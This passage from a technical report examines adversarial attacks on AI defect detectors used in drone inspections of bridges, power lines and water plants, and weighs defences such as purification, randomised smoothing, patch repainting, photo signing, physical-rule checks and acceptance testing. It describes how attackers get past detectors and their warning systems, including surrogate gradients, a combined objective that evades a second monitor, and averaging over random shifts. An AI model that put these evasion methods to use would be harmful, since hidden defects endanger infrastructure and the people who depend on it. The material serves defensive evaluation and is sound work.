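The search for the most similar patch does not give an attacker a steady gradient, because a small change to the picture can switch the match to a different stored patch. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the distance and used its gradient instead. With a budget of 8/255, their attack reduced the score to 25.8. An operator who had seen ordinary gradient attacks fail on this detector might have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

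The first proposed defence relies on the perturbation being fitted to the exact grid into which the network divides the picture. The software scores the unshifted photograph and seven copies shifted by up to seven pixels in each direction, then takes the median score for each patch. The second defence is a form of purification, which is meant to remove a perturbation's effect before the detector scores the image. A small network trains on noisy and attacked copies of the four photographs, learning to turn the description of a perturbed patch back into that of the clean one.

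With both defences, the detector scored 97.7 on clean photographs and 76.2 under attack. The purifier provides most of the protection on whole pictures. The detector scored 78.4 under attack with the purifier alone and 53.7 with the shifts alone. Khan and Krawczyk still prefer the combination because it is much better at locating the damage.

The score under attack rose from 65.1 with one reference photograph to 82.6 with eight. On MPDD, a collection of painted and bare metal parts, the defended detector scored only 59.4 under attack with four photographs, and that score varied by about four points depending on the random choices in each run. A utility could improve on these results cheaply by photographing more defect-free components.

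Khan and Krawczyk report that their detector beats PatchGuard on MVTec under attack, 76.2 to 68.3. They list PatchGuard's clean score as 92.7, although its developers report 88.1. A different attack can't change a clean score, so the two figures presumably come from different training runs. Khan and Krawczyk say they also repeated the COBRA tests, with a 20-step attack instead of 1,000 steps, yet their COBRA scores match the original ones to the decimal. Comparing the three detectors would be safer after one team has tested them all the same way.

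### Smoothing, and what a certificate covers

A better attack could still lower any of these scores. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead, though only for small changes to a particular photograph. The software makes perhaps 1,000 copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority verdict. If a share p of noisy copies gets the verdict "crack", and the only alternative is "non-crack", no perturbation with an L2 size below R can overturn the majority:

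R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left.

The formula comes from the worst case. An attacker who moves the photograph by a distance R moves all its noisy copies by the same distance. The votes for "crack" fall fastest if the boundary between the two verdicts is flat and perpendicular to the direction of the move. In that case, the share of votes for "crack" drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), and it reaches one half when R equals σΦ⁻¹(p).

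If σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the model classifies 90 per cent of the noisy copies as "crack", then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is about 0.32. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads a perturbation of size 0.32 evenly over them, each value changes by about a fifth of one brightness step. The noise typically changes each value by 64 steps, about 300 times as much.

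The certificate is mathematically sound but covers only very small perturbations. Changing every pixel value by four steps produces a perturbation with an L2 size of about 6.1, 19 times the certified limit. The model may still give the right answer, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. A printed patch that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each value there by half the brightness scale has an L2 size of about 43.

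More noise increases R only if the model can still recognise the defect. Raising σ to 0.5 would double R to 0.64 if p stayed at 0.9. But a crack two pixels wide and slightly darker than the concrete may disappear in that much noise, and p would then fall towards one half and R towards zero. Smoothing will probably work better for large, high-contrast faults, such as a missing insulator, than for hairline cracks.

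The software also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so it should use a cautious lower estimate. Even if 900 of 1,000 copies receive a "crack" verdict, the true share could be below 90 per cent. If the lower estimate is not above one half, the software should issue no certificate and pass the photograph to a person.

### Removing the patch

A certificate for faint changes does not protect against a printed pattern, so developers have looked for ways to remove the pattern before the detector processes the picture. In *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) tested this approach on drone photographs of vehicles. They attacked seven lightweight detectors with patches covering 20 per cent of each vehicle's bounding box. On average, the patches hid 84 per cent of the vehicles the detectors would otherwise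 have found.

Plain grey patches of the same size hid 53 per cent. Much of the damage therefore came simply from covering part of a small object. On a power line, a plastic bag or a bird's nest can hide a component in the same way, without any attacker.

Their defence is a small network that repaints the covered part. They trained it to restore the original pixels in pictures of vehicles partly covered with ordinary textures. The training used no adversarial patches and did not depend on the detector, so an operator could replace the detector without retraining the defence. The defence reduced the share of hidden vehicles from 84 to 59 per cent. That is a useful gain, but an adversarial patch still hides slightly more vehicles from the defended detector than a plain grey patch hides from an undefended one.

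Pathak and colleagues also printed patches and put them on toy cars, which they photographed from one to six feet away. As a proof of concept, they show one car that the detector found again after the repainting. They acknowledge that patterns unlike the training textures would probably get past the defence, and they report no attack designed to do so.

Repainting can also hide real defects. A network that learns to restore undamaged insulators may repair a broken one in the picture, and the detector would then report it as intact. The same could happen with Khan and Krawczyk's purifier, which learns only from undamaged items. Their training reduces the risk by penalising changes to clean descriptions. The clean score did not fall on MVTec, but it dropped from 78.7 to 76.3 on MPDD. An operator who uses either method should keep the original photograph and check how often the cleaning step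 hides real damage when there is no attack.

### Detecting an attack instead of resisting it

Developers can also try to detect that a picture has been altered, without trying to undo the alteration. Some train a second model to distinguish attacked pictures from clean ones. Others blur or shrink the picture slightly and compare the model's verdicts before and after, because a finely tuned perturbation may stop working while a real crack should remain visible. Khan and Krawczyk's shifted copies could also help detect attacks if the software raised a warning whenever the copies' scores differed sharply.

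Such a warning system does not have to judge the picture correctly, because an inspector can look at it. The operator can also leave a well-performing detector unchanged. The difficulty is again that attacks are rare, so most warnings may be false. Suppose an attacker alters the four photographs of one defect in a survey of 20,000, and the system catches 95 per cent of altered pictures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. The inspector would receive about 200 false warnings and four real ones. Checking them all at eight seconds each would take less than half an hour, which is manageable if the false-warning rate stays that low. Dirty lenses, glare and heavy compression could raise it considerably.

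An attacker who knows about the warning system has to fool two models at once. If both have usable gradients, the attacker can add their scores together and lower the sum:

find the perturbation δ within the budget that minimises crack score(x + δ) + λ × warning score(x + δ)

λ sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding the warning. If the first attempt hides the crack but triggers the warning, the attacker increases λ and tries again. Having to avoid the warning makes the attack harder, and sometimes no perturbation within the budget will both hide the crack and avoid the warning. But a test in which the attacker ignores the warning system gives almost no information about how often that happens.

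### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is essential for testing any defence that adds a step before or after the model, because such a step can block an ordinary attack merely by making its gradient useless. If software rounds pixel values, for instance, tiny changes to them often have no effect on the output, and the calculated gradient is zero. The model is as fragile as before, and an attacker who replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation can again find a perturbation that fools the model.

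Random processing steps cause a similar false sense of security. A perturbation prepared for one position of the image may fail when the software shifts the image at random. The attacker can get around this with expectation over transformation, which here means calculating the gradient for many random shifts and following the average.

Khan and Krawczyk tested their own defence this way. Their adaptive attacker averaged over ten shifts at each step, used a smooth approximation of the shifting, and included the purifier in the calculation. The MVTec score fell from 76.2 to 67.1, still far above the undefended detector's 25.8 but slightly below the 68.3 they list for PatchGuard. Their claimed lead over PatchGuard therefore disappears once the attacker accounts for the defence.

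On VisA, another set of factory images, their adaptive attack was slightly weaker than the ordinary one, leaving a score of 62.5 compared with 61.8. A real attacker could try both and use the better one for each picture, so the true score must be 61.8 or lower, and the adaptive attack evidently did not find the worst perturbations. It may also share the flaw in PatchGuard's tests, since Khan and Krawczyk describe an attack that raises the scores of undamaged patches in damaged items. Their claim that the result rules out a defence based on spoiled gradients is therefore too strong, though the partial protection looks real.

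COBRA and PatchGuard have no separate cleaning step to bypass, so a white-box attack on the whole model already takes account of the defence. A good test of them still needs an attack that is strong enough and has the right aim. In tests by Mirzaei's team on MVTec, COBRA scored 83.4 against a black-box attack, 79.8 against the one-step gradient method, 75.1 against 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, and 74.8 against the strongest, an automated attack that adapts its search to the model. This order is reassuring, because a black-box attack that did more damage than the white-box ones would have suggested that the gradients were misleading the attacker.

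PatchGuard's MVTec score also fell under other attacks, from 71.1 to 69.2 with one designed for segmentation models. Both teams had to replace part of AutoAttack, the standard set of strong attacks, because that part only works on models with at least three possible answers. If a supplier advertises a detector that only labels items "intact" or "damaged" as "tested with AutoAttack", the buyer should therefore ask which version the supplier used.

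### What a drone can run

The defences differ widely in how much computing they need during an inspection. The times in the table are estimates based on the 0.14 seconds per image that Farahani and colleagues measured on drone-class hardware, assuming that each extra run of the model takes as long as the first. The 4 per cent for patch removal is a rough guide because it comes from Pathak's tests on other detectors.

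| Defence | Work for each photograph | Time per photograph | Time for 20,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | One run | 0.14 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Patch removal | One run plus about 4 per cent | 0.15 seconds | 49 minutes |
| Shifted copies | Eight runs | 1.1 seconds | 6 hours |
| Randomised smoothing | 1,000 runs | 140 seconds | 32 days |

A drone that takes a still photograph every second or two could barely process eight shifted copies of each one in time, and it could not smooth every photograph in flight. Patch removal is much easier to fit on board because Pathak's repainting network has about 1.2 million adjustable numbers, compared with 7 to 21 million in the detectors it protects.

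In the bridge workflow, the model runs on a workstation after the flight, so six extra hours might be acceptable. But an operator would probably still have to reserve smoothing for a few critical components and choose them by their position on the structure. Choosing only the photographs that the model had flagged would leave out every defect that an attacker had hidden.

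## Protecting the input, checking the verdict and testing the system

Even hardened detectors misjudge many manipulated images, so an operator needs safeguards that still work when the model is wrong. Some safeguards protect images or sensor readings before they reach the model. Others check the model's verdict against separate evidence or limit the damage a wrong verdict can do.

### Signing photographs on the drone

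A digital signature shows whether anyone has changed a photograph since the drone signed it. The drone calculates a hash, a short code that would almost certainly differ if even one bit of the file changed, and signs it with a private key. The utility checks the signature with the matching public key. Parrot's *Photo Signature* describes this feature on the company's ANAFI Ai drone, which uses a protected chip to sign photographs and their metadata, including the drone's serial number, the GPS position and the time.

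Signing is a strong defence against a contractor who alters files after the flight. Any change to a photograph breaks its signature, whether it shifts one pixel by one brightness step or retouches a crack out of the picture, so the perturbation budget no longer matters. Deleting a photograph breaks no signature, however, so the utility also has to compare the files it receives with the flight plan.

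A signature does not protect against a pattern in the scene, because the camera photographs the pattern and the drone signs it along with everything else. It also does not protect against sound that blurs the picture, or a contractor who labels a photograph of a good weld as the bad one. GPS might expose the swap if the welds are far apart, but not if they are side by side. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) says more generally that checking a signature cannot establish that the scene is true. *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and partners in three other countries, gives a similar warning.

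Many cameras and editing programs attach a signed history to files, using a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove this history, so its absence proves nothing about a picture found online. A utility decides which drones its contractors fly, so it can reject every unsigned photograph, provided it checks signatures before any software crops or compresses the files. Parrot's checking tool has an option to skip unsigned pictures. If an operator uses it, an attacker can avoid the check by removing the signature.

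The software that checks signatures can also fail. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analyse the C2PA standard and advise against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. In one example, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. The team also changed the GPS position in a signed photograph from a Google phone, and the checking software did not detect the change.

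Signatures can expire too. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image that passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. Engineers may need to compare bridge surveys many years apart, so a utility should check photographs when they arrive and record the results. Parrot describes using its own signature files rather than C2PA records, so these flaws may not apply to its drones. A buyer should still ask how the supplier handles stolen keys and expired certificates.

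### Trusted hardware and protected links

An attacker who copies a drone's private key can sign any picture. Jang (2025) writes in *Signing Right Away* that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the built-in software of Canon and Nikon cameras. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes a prototype built with special software for Canon cameras. The prototype keeps the key in a chip designed to prevent anyone from copying it.

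A false picture can still enter before the device signs it. Jang points out that the connection between a camera's image sensor and its processor usually has no encryption or authentication. Someone who opens the device can feed in a fabricated picture, and the device will sign it as genuine. Jang proposes that the sensor and processor first verify each other's identity. The sensor then attaches a code to each frame that reveals any change, and numbers the frames so that nobody can replay an old one. The car industry already has a similar standard for driver-assistance cameras. An attacker would need time alone with the drone to exploit this weakness, so locked storage and seals on the housing also help.

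The trusted execution environment described earlier protects more of the process. *TEE‑Protected Drone Inspection for Critical Infrastructure* describes a design in which the utility's server checks before each flight that the protected area of the drone's processor contains the right program. The server sends the key for encrypting the inspection data only if this check passes. The program processes, encrypts and signs the data inside the protected area, so a dishonest pilot or malicious software elsewhere on the drone cannot alter the results unnoticed.

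The design is weaker against false data from the sensors, which are outside the protected area. It relies on an autoencoder to flag altered images and unexpected changes of route, but attackers evaded autoencoders in the water-plant experiments. It also assumes that the utility's own servers are secure, so it does not address an intruder on the inspection workstation. The utility can reduce that risk by checking each signature again just before the model reads the file.

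An encrypted and authenticated radio link stops an attacker from viewing or changing pictures in transit. If the drone has already signed the pictures, the utility would detect a change even on an unprotected link, but an attacker could still study them. Neither measure prevents jamming, which can block the pictures and leave a gap in the survey.

Authentication can protect a sensor reading only from the point where a device attaches a code to it. Many old sensors cannot attach one, and tampering with a sensor that can produces a false reading with a valid code. CISA recommends that plants push data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the OT network. This stops an attacker from using a compromised model to get into the plant's network, but it does not stop false readings from reaching the model.

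### Comparing the verdict with other evidence

A signature cannot reveal a false scene, so the operator needs evidence that the attacker has not altered. ISAGCA's *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a guest article on an industrial security group's blog, recommends comparing a camera's verdict with other measurements and referring disagreements to a person. It claims that fooling two or three sources is "exponentially harder" than fooling one, but this depends on the sources.

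Adding a thermal camera may help less than an operator expects. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes a single patch that deceives detectors that use both visible and infrared images. The patch exploits differences in how strongly materials give off heat. A better second test measures something the pattern cannot change. The striking test used in Seoul does this, because a printed sheet would not make damaged concrete sound intact when struck. Such tests take longer than photography, so an operator would probably reserve them for critical spots.

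Software can also compare two models' answers to the same picture. In a road test described in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a car approached a stop sign printed with a pattern designed to fool its object detector. The detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but a segmentation model still marked the sign, and the disagreement triggered a warning. A pattern designed to fool both models could remove the disagreement, but the test does not show how hard that would be, because its pattern targeted only the detector.

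Overlapping photographs allow a similar comparison without extra flying. If the model finds a crack in one picture but not in five others of the same spot, software can send all six to an inspector. This can expose a pattern that hides the crack only from certain angles, or an intruder who altered only some of the files. The comparison fails when a fixed pattern hides the crack in every view, as in the survey calculation. A second flight with a different camera, at another distance and time of day, makes it less likely that the pattern will hide the crack in every picture.

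Comparing a new survey with earlier ones can show that a known defect has been hidden. A wide crack rarely disappears without a repair, so if the last survey recorded one and the new survey reports sound concrete, someone should look for the repair order. This check cannot find a new defect, or an old one that a pattern has hidden in every survey. It also needs accurate positions, because a small error could match the old crack with sound concrete beside it. An operator can measure how much each comparison helps by hiding known defects during a trial survey.

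### Physical rules that limit an attacker

Physical rules are especially useful in a plant, where readings depend on one another. Water does not disappear from a closed tank, so

floor area × change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, with 30 cubic metres of water flowing in and 20 flowing out each hour. The level should rise by one metre an hour. If an attacker reports a constant level, the reading soon contradicts the flow meters.

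Suppose the rule allows a difference of 0.1 metres an hour for measurement error. If the flow readings are accurate and the attacker controls only the level reading, the reported level must rise by at least 0.9 metres an hour to pass the check. At that rate, an inflow that should stop after a one-metre rise will stop after 67 minutes instead of 60, and the water will be only about 11 centimetres too high. An attacker who also controls the outflow reading can report 30 cubic metres an hour, which makes a constant level look correct. The check therefore needs at least one reading that does not pass through the same controller as the others.

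*ConfGuard* (2026) compared three defences for a predictive-maintenance system: such a limit, based on a quantity that the equipment itself constrains, a detector that measures distance from normal data, and an adversarially trained model. All three stopped a fixed perturbation prepared in advance. Against an adaptive attacker, the detector failed on 50.4 per cent of the sets of readings from healthy equipment, the adversarially trained model on 48.5 per cent, and the physical limit on 4.6 per cent. The limit's advantage is that engineers can calculate in advance how far an attacker could go without crossing it. The paper does not claim that the limit detects more attacks than a well-tuned detector.

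A large set of rules can still give poor coverage. The SWaT water plant had 23 rules, but Jia and colleagues report that 71 per cent of the altered inputs caught by the rules had broken the same one, which concerns two pumps. They also report that seven rules were never broken. An attacker who learned to satisfy the pump rule could therefore remove most of the protection. A plant should limit how often anyone can test inputs against its rules without raising an alarm, so that attackers find it harder to learn how to satisfy them.

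Physical checks also help against poisoning. In *BALLAST* (2026), a defence for industrial control systems, adding an independent physical check to a trained model cut the success rate of poisoning from 78.5 to 12.1 per cent. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) screened contributions to a shared anomaly detector for water plants against physical rules, which removed 66 to 92 per cent of the damage from targeted poisoning. Neither figure measures evasion. The rules in the second study gave no protection where the plant had no meters, and this limit applies to both kinds of attack.

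### Reviewing the pictures marked clean

The evidence of a hiding attack is in the pictures that nobody reviews, so an inspector should check some of them. In the invented survey of 20,000 photographs, the attack left 280 pictures of defects among the 19,684 that the model had not flagged. If an inspector checked 200 of these at random and recognised every defect, the chance of finding at least one would be about 94 per cent. Without an attack, the same check would still find a missed defect in about a third of surveys because of the model's ordinary errors, so finding one is a reason to check more pictures but does not prove an attack.

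Random checks are much weaker against an attacker who hides only one defect. If the defect appears in four photographs, a sample of 200 has only a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. To raise that to 95 per cent, the inspector would have to review more than half of the pictures marked clean. It is better to review every photograph of the most critical parts and sample the rest at random. The reviewer should open the original file without seeing the model's verdict, and contractors should not know in advance which pictures the utility will check. Adding a few pictures of known defects would show how often reviewers miss them.

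### Limiting action and falling back

Where a model can act automatically, the plant needs limits that the model cannot change. Suppose a controller lets an AI system change a chemical dose by at most 5 per cent an hour. Persistent false readings could raise the dose by about 28 per cent in five hours, so the controller also needs fixed upper and lower limits. These limits give operators more time to notice an attack, but an attacker can still cause harm within them, so the plant also needs a safety device with its own sensor, such as the float switch described earlier.

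CISA also advises owners to decide in advance when to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and to include ways to bypass the AI in their emergency procedures. It warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. A vision-language model should therefore not be able to close an inspection order by itself.

An attacker may try to trigger the fallback with false alarms, because manual inspection is slower and more expensive. The operator needs enough trained people to keep manual inspection going for as long as an investigation takes, and should practise it while the AI is working. Otherwise staff may keep using a suspect model because they have no workable alternative.

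Investigators will need the original photographs and readings, the model version, its scores and the alarm threshold at the time. ISAGCA recommends storing raw images on media that nobody can overwrite. Storage costs little for many surveys, since the 77-mile inspection in Florida produced only 140 gigabytes. The utility can also run a later model on the old files. A perturbation fitted to the first model may not fool the later one, so a different verdict on the same photograph could reveal an attack that went unnoticed.

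### An acceptance test

Before putting a system into use, a utility should test it against the attackers it expects. It should first write down the attackers' knowledge, access and perturbation budget, and the results that would count as a failure. For a bridge survey, the most important result is the share of defects that the model misses in every photograph. The utility also needs the number of false alarms per survey and the time staff take to clear them.

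Digital tests should use several budgets, because a defence that works against changes of one size may fail against another. Jia and colleagues trained models to recognise altered SWaT data. Models trained on 10 per cent changes to sensor readings were 99 per cent accurate on changes of that size, but only 50 per cent accurate on 1 per cent changes, which is no better than guessing. The budgets in the factory-image experiments ranged from two to eight brightness steps, but a utility has to choose budgets that suit its own cameras and contractors. For a plant, a realistic budget might be all the readings that pass through one controller.

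Physical trials should use retired components or a test slab, and cover the distances, angles and light of a normal inspection. The tester photographs each defect alone, then with a plain sheet placed in the scene, and then with an adversarial pattern of the same size. The plain sheet shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the object. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) found that patches beside a vehicle worked in digital tests, while patches on the vehicle worked in both digital and physical tests. The study used only one detector, but the difference is a good reason to test both positions.

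Defences need physical trials too. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test with 30 kinds of patch and 540 photographs, taken at five light levels and from three, six and nine metres. One defence that had done well in digital tests did worse than many others here because it often mistook people for patches. An inspection system could mistake a damaged insulator for a patch and remove it from the picture. A trial of such a system therefore needs to include ordinary defects with no patch nearby, as well as attacked ones.

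The utility should test the system separately against attacks that hide defects and attacks that cause false alarms, because a system can resist one kind and fail against the other. It should give the testers full details of the defences, including the cross-checks, so that they can design adaptive attacks. The staff who review alarms should take part in some trials without being told which pictures have been altered.

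CISA recommends testing first on separate test equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only later in the live plant. False readings should stay on the test equipment, because in a live plant they could move real valves.

If none of 300 independent attacks succeeds, the utility can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 1 per cent. The reason is that an attack with a 1 per cent success rate would fail 300 times in a row with probability

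0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. More generally, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failed attacks.

The trials have to be independent. Ten nearly identical photographs of each of 30 arrangements are closer to 30 trials than 300, which makes the bound about 10 per cent. The bound also applies only to the tested attack under the tested conditions, so a different pattern might succeed every time.

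### Retesting and questions for suppliers

A model update changes the weights, so earlier test results no longer show how well the system resists attack. The utility should retest after any update, and after changing the camera, the image compression, the alarm threshold or the hardware that runs the model. It can reuse the old attacked pictures for a quick first check, but they were fitted to the old model, so a full retest requires new attacks against the new one.

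The utility can write the answers to these questions into the contract. The questions about hosting, disclosure and switching off the AI follow CISA's advice on dealing with suppliers.

- Which attacks did you test, with what budgets, and did the testers know the defences?
- What share of defects did the system miss in every view, both with and without an attack?
- How many false alarms did it raise in each case?
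- Where does the model run, which outside components does it contain, and can it work without an internet connection?
- Will you tell us before you change the model, and if you discover that it can give improper advice?
- Can we keep all the original inputs and scores, and check them with another supplier's model?
- Can we switch off the AI without losing the rest of the system?

A product can still be useful if its supplier has run only ordinary accuracy tests, but the utility should assume that an attacker can change the verdict and plan its other safeguards accordingly.

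### Safeguards at each point of entry

| Where the attacker gets in | Main safeguards | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern or text in the scene | Different views, a physical test of critical spots, human review of some clean pictures | A pattern that works in every view of a spot nobody checks |
| Sound aimed at the camera or its stabiliser | Image-quality checks, matching pictures to the flight plan, a repeat flight | Slight blur that hides a thin crack but passes the quality check |
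| Hardware between the image sensor and processor | Authenticated sensor connection, seals, locked storage | Devices without such a connection, or tampering with the sensor itself |
| Radio link | Encryption, authentication, signed photographs | Jamming that leaves gaps in the survey |
| Stored photographs | Signatures checked just before use, access controls, copies that nobody can overwrite | Stolen keys, faulty checking software, changes to the recorded verdict |
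| Contractor who takes the photographs | Signing on the drone, position and time checks, surprise reinspection | A genuine photograph of the wrong component nearby |
| Plant sensor or its wiring | A second sensor with separate wiring, physical rules, an independent safety device | Quantities the plant does not measure, or small changes within the rule's tolerance |
| Plant network | Authenticated readings, separated networks, rules that use readings from several controllers | An intruder who controls all the related readings |
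| Signals near a radio receiver that detects drones | A camera or radar to confirm the alarm | A drone that the second sensor also misses |
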